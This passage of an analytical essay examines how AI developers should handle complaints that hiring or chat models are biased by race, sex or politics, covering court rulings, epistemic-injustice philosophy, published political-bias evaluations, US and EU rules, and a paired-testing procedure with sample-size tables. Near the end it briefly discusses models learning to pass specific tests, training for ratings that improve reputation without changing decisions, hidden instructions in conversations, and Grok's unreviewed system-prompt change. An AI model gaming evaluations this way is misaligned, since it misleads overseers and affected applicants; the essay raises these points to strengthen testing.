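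None of these reasons depends on how common discrimination against majorities is. The law professor Nicole Porter makes this point in Bloomberg Law's *Despite Unanimous Ruling, Court Appears Split on Discrimination* (2025), noting that the Court said nothing about the rule's rationale. Courts often set aside relevant information for the sake of fairness, as when a judge keeps a defendant's earlier convictions from a jury. So the ruling doesn't show that the statistics were wrong or that base rates are useless as evidence. It interprets an employment law and doesn't address how a developer should determine whether its model has a fault.

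An equal standard also doesn't guarantee that juries will believe all workers equally. A law firm's note on the case, *Supreme Court confirms that no different standard applies*, suggests that majority-group workers may still find discrimination harder to prove because juries may be less inclined to believe them, but it gives no data. The Legal Defense Fund argues that these workers don't fare worse in court, and cites a study in which white men were three times as likely to win as non-white women. But that study covered people who alleged discrimination on two or more grounds, and a white man might have sued over his religion. A high success rate is also compatible with a harsher standard, because if courts dismissed majority-group workers' weaker claims early, the remaining claims would win more often.

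Justice Clarence Thomas, in a separate opinion that Justice Neil Gorsuch joined, disputed the statistics. He wrote that many of the country's largest employers had openly discriminated against people they considered part of a majority. The Equal Protection Project argued in its brief that such discrimination was rare when courts invented the rule in 1981 but is now common. The evidence reviewed earlier supports neither side fully. It includes well-documented cases of the kind Thomas described, but the large experiments on entry-level hiring found no such discrimination.

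Thomas's other objection, that a rule about majorities requires deciding who belongs to one, applies more directly to software. Women are a majority in the United States and in nursing but a minority in construction. The appeals court in Washington applied the rule to a white worker while acknowledging that white people were a minority in the city. The problem is worse for a chatbot with users in a hundred countries. Chinese people are a small minority in America and the great majority in China, so a developer would have to choose one of those populations before deciding whether to discount a complaint from a Chinese user.

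A white former editor at The New York Times has already cited the ruling in joining an EEOC suit that accuses the paper of denying him a promotion, according to Law360's *White Editor Leans On Ames In EEOC's New York Times Suit*. Ames herself sued the agency again in July 2026. She says it retaliated by confining her to one room and telling colleagues not to speak to her, according to Romero (2026), in *Ames alleges Ohio youth agency retaliated after her Supreme Court win*. She also says it gave a promotion she wanted to someone who had sat on her interview panel and never applied. No court has tested these claims. But whether the successful candidate applied is a matter of record, and it doesn't depend on how often heterosexual people suffer discrimination.

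### Giving a speaker less credit

Philosophers have asked whether it can be wrong to doubt someone because of the group she belongs to, even when the doubt seems reasonable. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when a listener's prejudice leads him to believe a speaker less than he should. Her best-known example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury won't believe a Black defendant whose account fits the evidence.

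Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice requires prejudice, so an honest mistake doesn't count. A developer probably wouldn't commit testimonial injustice if it discounted a group's complaints because careful measurements had shown them to be less reliable. But it would if the developer discounted them because of a general impression that white men who allege bias are cranks, or that Black women are quick to take offence. The evidence for the second premise is so thin that confidently discounting either group's complaints seems to rest more on impression than on measurement.

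The concept therefore applies in both directions, but Fricker gives a reason to think the cases aren't equally serious. She distinguishes systematic injustice, which follows a person through work, court, medicine and politics, from incidental injustice, which affects a person in one setting. A white man dismissed by a complaints team will usually find that other institutions believe him, while a Black woman may find that they don't believe her either. The wrong done to him is smaller, but the complaints team still has to avoid it.

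José Medina argues that giving some people too much credit also matters, because listeners judge credibility by comparison. If a developer's staff are working through a queue of complaints and believe one group's without checking, the time they spend on unnecessary fixes isn't available for anyone else. An employer that believed every allegation of racism and doubted every allegation of reverse racism would be making two errors, even if it thought of the first as generosity.

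### Judging a person by a group's numbers

Accurate statistics raise a different worry. L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. If the organisers sue one spectator at random, the chance that he sneaked in is 50.1%, and civil courts normally require only that a claim be more likely true than not. Yet almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to make him pay on this evidence alone.

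David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) offered the explanation that the organisers' evidence isn't sensitive to the truth about this particular man, because it would be exactly the same if he had bought a ticket. A witness who says she saw him climb the fence could be mistaken, but she probably wouldn't say so if he had walked in through the gate. Survey results have the same weakness as the count of spectators without tickets. Pew's figures would be identical whether or not a model had marked down the white applicant who is complaining, but the result of rerunning his application would probably depend on whether it had.

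The same objection applies to a developer that accepts a Black applicant's complaint because Kline and colleagues found that employers tend to favour white names. Their results would be the same whether or not the model had treated her unfairly, so they are a poor basis for concluding anything about her application, though they do give developers a good reason to test hiring models.

Some philosophers, including Rima Basu, go further and argue that such judgements can wrong a person even when they are probably true, because people owe each other more than beliefs of this sort. A much-discussed example is the historian John Hope Franklin, who was hosting a dinner at his club in Washington when a white woman took him for an attendant and asked him to fetch her coat. Most Black men in the building may well have been staff. A user who learned that the developer had given his complaint the lowest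 priority because of his race would have much the same grievance as Franklin, and showing him the survey would not resolve it.

Frederick Schauer defended generalisations in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), arguing that almost every decision relies on them. Airline pilots, for example, must retire at a fixed age although some older pilots are excellent. Even an eyewitness is credible only because eyewitnesses in general are right fairly often. This is a strong reply to anyone who would ban statistics altogether, but Schauer also thought that race may need special treatment, because people tend to give it more weight than it deserves. An airline accepts a crude rule about age partly because testing each pilot's future health is difficult, so a developer that can test the actual case has less excuse for relying on a generalisation.

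### Reasons to favour disadvantaged groups

Others agree that complaints should count unequally but would give more weight to those from groups that have historically faced discrimination. The Legal Defense Fund defends a moderate version of this view in its brief. It agrees that the law protects everybody and that the appeals court treated Ames too rigidly. But it argues that courts should consider who has been, and still is, more likely to suffer discrimination, and that a majority-group worker can't point to that history as support.

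History gives a developer some evidence about what a model has learned, because the model's training text comes from a society with that history. Before anyone had tested language models, a developer would have been sensible to look first for bias against Black people. Test results on the model in question are much better evidence, and they sometimes show the opposite bias. A developer that still relied on history after seeing those results would make the same mistake as one that relied on opinion polls.

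The argument from power is more persuasive. Musk could reach millions of people with his charge without giving an example, and Goldman Sachs raised two women's credit limits within days of complaints by their well-known husbands. People with no audience depend on the ordinary complaint form. This justifies extra care with complaints from people whom nobody else will hear, many of whom will belong to disadvantaged groups. It gives little reason for extra care with a famous Black executive's complaint, but it does apply to one from an unemployed white man in a small town.

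The same fault may also harm some groups more than others. A model that loses every applicant one interview does more damage to someone who would have had two than to someone who would have had ten. If employers already contact Black applicants less often, the fault will on average hurt them more. This is a good reason to investigate some complaints first, but it affects how much harm a fault would do, not how likely the fault is to exist. A developer that treated Black applicants' complaints as more likely to be true for this reason would misjudge how common the fault was. When the developer knows a person's circumstances, it can set priorities by those instead of by race.

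The hardest objection is that if a developer treats every complaint equally, harmed people in groups that complain less can receive less attention. Going by Raval's estimates, an agency that investigated a fixed share of fraud complaints would investigate about 2.6 times as many per victim in areas with no Black residents as in areas with only Black residents. Complaint campaigns make this imbalance worse.

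Discounting by the perception gap wouldn't correct this, because believing that discrimination occurs is a poor predictor of who complains. A paired rerun helps somewhat, since it compares two groups and can reveal bias against either one. If a white applicant's complaint leads a developer to test salary estimates, the test may show that the model estimates lower salaries for Black applicants. But a developer that ran these tests only in response to complaints could learn a great deal about job interviews and never examine software that ranks hospital patients, because those patients don't know they have been ranked.

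## An even-handed procedure for handling complaints

The large AI developers test for bias without waiting for complaints, but the tests they describe in most detail are about politics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, taken from the platforms of the main American parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has five questions, with wording that ranges from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. A second model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as its own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

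On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The models showed more bias in response to charged liberal questions than to charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show political bias, but that total includes responses unrelated to politics, such as recipes and computer code. If only one response in 1,000 dealt with politics, up to a tenth of the political responses could be biased and the estimate would still be correct.

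Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair contains requests from opposite political sides, such as one about Democratic health policy and one about Republican health policy, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the model helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic tested its own models with the standing instructions used on its website but gave Gemini and GPT-5 none, and it acknowledges that such differences may affect the results. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, so scores have hardly changed and the test has little room to show improvement.

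When GPT-5 graded the same answers, it agreed with Claude 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. This agreement doesn't show that the grades are accurate, since both models may miss the same problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

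Neither test varies a person's race or sex and compares the results. A model could write equally good essays for both parties and still rank white men or Black women lower for a job. The demographic tests in the companies' system cards don't cover hiring decisions either.

### What the American and European rules require

President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It cites complaints much like those about Gemini, including one about a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements. It also lists discrimination by race or sex among the faults models should avoid, but it doesn't mention reports from users.

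The Office of Management and Budget's December 2025 memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, required each agency to have a process by 11 March 2026 for its own users to report outputs that break the two principles. Vendors must also offer a way to send feedback, and a general inbox is enough. The memo doesn't require anyone to rerun a reported prompt or reply to the person who sent it. The process covers only the staff who use a model, so a citizen can't use it to complain when an agency processes their application with one. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

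An agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation, so it matters how the agency decides that a violation occurred. Lawfare, a legal publication, found it unclear how the budget office expects a model to determine whether an analysis is accurate. For bias, the memo suggests agencies might ask for results from pairs of prompts on political topics, but it doesn't suggest pairs that differ in race or sex.

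A draft contract clause from June 2026 would help vendors more than complainants. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that before ending a contract, the government would have to notify the vendor of a violation in writing, disclose enough for the vendor to understand the finding, and allow time to fix the problem. An agency would therefore need better evidence than a forwarded screenshot.

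The European Union's AI Act gives complaints a firmer legal basis. Under Article 85, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act may complain to a national market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account. The complainant doesn't have to be the person affected. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems, including hiring tools, to make a decision that seriously affects them. In hiring, the employer must give the explanation, and it covers only the applicant's own case, so she still won't know how the tool would have ranked her under another name.

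The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* calls complaints from individuals "an essential contribution" to enforcement. Yet in April 2026, eight months after the deadline for countries to appoint authorities, its list showed a national contact point for only 8 of the 27 member states, and three of those were provisional. Some of the others may have had an authority that wasn't yet listed. New York's experience with its hiring law suggests that few people will complain if they have to work out for themselves where to go.

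### Seeming fair and being fair

A developer might also want people to see its model as fair, whatever the tests find. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 contested political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked 10,007 Americans which way the answers leaned. The raters made 180,126 judgements and saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions (Harrison 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven.

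The researchers then told the models to answer neutrally, which reduced perceived slant, especially among Republicans, and made users more satisfied, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Hall reports on a later round in *AI's Political Architecture*, published in his newsletter, Free Systems. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that raters had judged unslanted. That counts against the suspicion that people call an answer biased whenever they disagree with it, although Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did.

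In that round, raters judged Musk's Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. Grok 4 had received one of the highest scores for even-handedness in Anthropic's test. Both results can be right, because Anthropic mostly asked models to help with one side's case and then the other's, while Hall's team asked open questions, such as whether to abolish the death penalty. A model can argue well for either side on request and still lean left when nobody tells it which side to take. Hall, who discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta, argues that companies shouldn't grade themselves and says models' ratings of slant often differ from the public's.

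Trust is a legitimate goal, because someone who thinks a chatbot is hostile to people like him may ignore its good advice, and if he expects the company to brush him off, he won't report a real fault. Questions of values, such as the death penalty, have no correct answer to check the model against, so the judgement of a broad group of readers is about as good a measure as anyone has. But a developer can check by counting whether a model shortlists fewer white men than otherwise identical Black women.

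Training a model to earn good ratings can therefore improve its reputation without changing its decisions. Suppose two versions of a screening tool reject the same people, but one adds a paragraph to each rejection about how carefully it weighed the applicant's experience. Applicants would probably rate that version as fairer, and a developer training for higher ratings would choose it. The neutral answers in the 2025 study used words like "balance", "careful" and "complex" more often, and a model can easily learn to use them.

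Ratings could even introduce a bias. Suppose a model treats all applicants alike, but many raters expect it to disfavour white people and mark down any shortlist with few white names. Training on their ratings would teach the model to favour white names. Raters who expected bias against Black applicants would teach it to favour Black names. Hall doesn't think perceptions should settle everything either. His example is from early 2024, when Gemini was asked whether Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more and said it was up to each individual to decide. He told Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea".

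### An unreviewed change to Grok

A developer has to test a change before users see it, whatever the change is meant to achieve. On 14 May 2025, Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that it did so even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. The claim of genocide is false, but Musk had made a similar accusation against the country's leaders.

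xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, at about 3:15 that morning. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company's review process for such changes "was circumvented", according to its statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI didn't say who had done it. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor the chatbot around the clock, SpaceDaily reported.

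xAI had also blamed an employee who broke a rule for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). In July, after the promised reforms, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and xAI removed another instruction from its prompt, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. If he is right, reviewers can't predict the effect of a new sentence in the prompt just by reading it.

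Users caught the May change within hours because the replies were plainly out of place. If an edit had raised or lowered white applicants' chances of an interview by one percentage point, no user would have noticed. A developer should therefore require a second person's approval and new paired tests for every change to a prompt, including changes made to fix a complaint.

### Recording the complaint and rerunning it

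Suppose a recruiter complains that a model ranks white male applicants lower. Her company gives it 20 applications for each vacancy and interviews the top five. She sends one example, a white man she would have interviewed but whom the model ranked ninth.

The developer should first record all 20 applications and the company's instructions exactly as the model received them, along with the model's version and settings, such as whether it reasoned before answering. The instructions matter because some gaps, like those Karvonen and Marks found, appear only when the prompt includes details about the company. The developer doesn't need to know her race or politics, but it does need her permission, and probably the company's, to keep applicants' personal data.

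It then reruns the ranking, changing only this applicant's name and other signs of race and sex. There are eight versions, one each for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women. Rankings vary from run to run, and models may rank whoever comes first in the list higher, so each version needs many runs with the applications in random order. If the white man reaches the top five in 20 of 50 runs and the Black woman in 28 of 50, the difference is 16 percentage points. Even without bias, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten.

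The developer should run a larger test whatever this first rerun shows. The model may disfavour white men in general without having changed this man's rank. It may also respond oddly to one application but treat white men fairly in other cases.

### How many pairs a test needs

For the larger test, the developer needs thousands of cases of the same kind. In each one it ranks an applicant against 19 competitors, changes the signs of race and sex, ranks the applicant again and notes whether each version made the top five. A real gap shows up most clearly among borderline applicants, since a brilliant applicant will make the shortlist whatever their name. But a test of only borderline applicants would exaggerate the effect on applicants as a whole, so the published figure should come from an ordinary mix of applicants.

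The number of pairs depends on two quantities. Let *p* be the share of pairs in which the two versions get different decisions, and *d* the gap the developer wants to be able to detect. In *n* pairs, the favoured version will win *nd* more often than the other on average, and chance moves that lead by a standard deviation of about √(*np*). For the usual 5% significance level, the lead has to exceed 1.96 standard deviations. To clear that bar 80% of the time (80% power), the average lead has to be another 0.84 standard deviations higher. Setting *nd* equal to 2.8√(*np*) and solving gives

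*n* ≈ 7.85*p*/*d*².

If the two versions get different decisions in 5% of pairs, detecting a gap of 1 percentage point takes 7.85 × 0.05/0.01², or about 3,900 pairs. About 195 of those pairs would have different decisions, and a true gap of 1 point would split them 117 to 78 on average. A split of 112 to 83 or more lopsided would be significant under McNemar's test. Halving the gap quadruples the number of pairs needed, so detecting a gap of half a point takes about 15,700.

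| Pairs with different decisions | To detect 2 pp | To detect 1 pp | To detect 0.5 pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 390 | 1,600 | 6,300 |
| 5% | 980 | 3,900 | 15,700 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 7,800 | 31,400 |

The developer won't know *p* beforehand, but a few hundred trial pairs will give a rough value. If many pairs share a vacancy, the developer will need more pairs than the table shows, because such pairs aren't fully independent.

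### A threshold fixed in advance

Before running the test, the developer should write down how large a gap would make it act. Otherwise it can see a gap of 0.9 points and then set the threshold at 1 point. The threshold should be the same whichever group does worse, for the same reasons that favour a single standard for complaints.

A test with 3,900 pairs has a margin of error of about 0.7 points. If the threshold is 1 point, the developer could repair the model when the result rules out zero but not a gap of 1 point or more. It could close the case when the result rules out a gap of that size in either direction. Otherwise, it could run more pairs.

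| Measured gap | Plausible range | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 pp | −0.5 to 0.9 pp | Closes the case |
| 0.6 pp | −0.1 to 1.3 pp | Runs more pairs |
| 1.2 pp | 0.5 to 1.9 pp | Repairs the model |

If the true gap is exactly 1 point, this rule leads to a repair 80% of the time and wrongly closes the case 2% or 3% of the time. If there is no gap, the developer makes an unnecessary repair 5% of the time, closes the case about 60% of the time, and has to keep testing the rest of the time. The developer should also decide beforehand how often it may extend the test, because each extra look at the results adds another chance of a false alarm.

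The recruiter complained about white men, but the developer should compare every pair of the eight versions. That makes 28 comparisons, so the developer needs a stricter significance level to avoid false alarms. The simplest correction divides the 5% level by 28. With that correction, detecting a gap of 1 point takes about 7,900 applicants in eight versions each, or roughly 63,000 rankings. The test would also show whether the model disfavours Asian women, even if none of them has complained.

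### Repair, retest and publication

If the test confirms a gap, the quickest fix is to add a sentence to the system prompt. Anthropic reports that such instructions can substantially affect political even-handedness. The developer could also retrain the model or edit its activations as Karvonen and Marks did. The recruiter's company could remove names from applications before the model processes them, but this won't help if the model infers race or sex from a college or a sports club.

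The developer should test the repair on applications that weren't used to design it, because a model can learn to pass a particular set of tests. It should run all eight versions again with the same threshold. A repair that turns a 1.2-point disadvantage for white men into an equal one for Black men has failed, and Gemini's pictures showed how far an overcorrection can go. The retest should also include tasks unrelated to hiring, since a few baseball questions would have exposed Grok's new instruction.

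Then the developer should publish the threshold and the date it was set, the number of pairs, how many went each way, and the results after the repair. Google's explanation of Gemini's pictures contained no such figures. The developer should publish the same detail when the results clear the model. If the test finds no gap above the threshold, the developer should tell the recruiter what test it ran and what size of gap the test could have missed. It shouldn't tell her that her complaint was false, because testing one task with one company's instructions can't establish that.

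### Where surveys help

Opinion surveys can improve several parts of this procedure, including the complaint form. Many people who have been treated badly are reluctant to call it discrimination, so a form that asks what the model did will probably collect more usable reports than one that asks whether it discriminated. A survey of users who had a bad experience but didn't report it would show which groups the form doesn't reach.

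Surveys can also help a developer recruit testers with different ideas about what to try. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked respondents what other questions they would put to the models and added some of these to the study. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes feedback sessions with users and civil society groups across the political spectrum. A similar panel for hiring tests should include both white men who suspect that employers disfavour them and Black women who suspect that employers favour white men, because each may suggest prompts that the developer's staff would not think of.

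Finally, surveys show what an audience already believes, which affects how a developer should explain a result. Readers who expect a gap of 15 points may suspect a cover-up if the developer reports 1 point, so the developer should show them the raw counts and let them rerun the prompts. Readers who assume that any bias must favour white people will need the same evidence if the result goes the other way.

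None of these uses requires judging who is telling the truth. The developer shouldn't use surveys to rank complainants by credibility, and the simplest safeguard is to leave the complainant's race, sex and politics out of the testing team's file. The team still needs to know which group the model allegedly disfavours to design the test.

### Cost, gaming and the choice of threshold

At an assumed price of five cents per ranking, the 63,000 rankings would cost about $3,200. Staff would probably cost more, since someone has to assemble realistic applications and check that both groups get equally strong ones. A developer could save money by starting with a small test, but with 500 pairs and *p* at 5%, it would reliably detect only gaps of about 2.8 points or more. It can reuse a large set of applications for later complaints about hiring, as long as it keeps some of them hidden from the people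 who train the model.

People can game the procedure. A campaign can submit 10,000 copies of one screenshot, but the extra copies have no effect if the developer runs one test per alleged fault rather than one per complaint. Someone can also regenerate an answer until the model says something offensive, or hide an instruction earlier in the conversation. The developer can counter both tricks by running the full conversation repeatedly with the groups swapped. So that it doesn't test only what people complain about, the developer should also reserve part of its testing budget for tasks and groups chosen at random.

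The developer has more opportunity to cheat than its critics do. It could choose easy applications, leave out the employer's instructions, train the model on the test, or set a threshold that it knows the model will pass. Anthropic acknowledges that the more dimensions a test of even-handedness includes, the fewer models will pass. It says it chose a middle course between thoroughness and what models could achieve. That may be reasonable for a first attempt, but a company shouldn't be the only judge of what its own product can be expected to achieve.

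No formula produces the right threshold, but it should depend on the selection rate as well as the plain difference. In the recruiter's case, a quarter of applicants make the shortlist, so a group whose rate falls by 1 point loses 4% of its places. If an employer shortlisted 2 applicants in every 100, the group would lose half its places from the same drop. The four-fifths rule takes the selection rate into account, but it is much too lenient for a paired test. At a selection rate of 25%, it would allow a gap of 5 points between applicants who are identical except for their group. Any threshold is only a rule for deciding when to spend money on a repair, and an employer that knowingly used a model with a racial gap of half a point could still be breaking the law.

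An outside panel would be a better judge than the developer alone. It could include employers, applicants and a statistician, with members who disagree about which groups face discrimination. Anthropic has invited several outside organisations, including a free-speech think tank and the Foundation for American Innovation, to review how Claude handles political conversations, and a developer could set up something similar for hiring. The panel should choose the threshold before it learns which group has complained, so that its members have to pick a number they could accept whether a complaint came from a white man or a Black woman.
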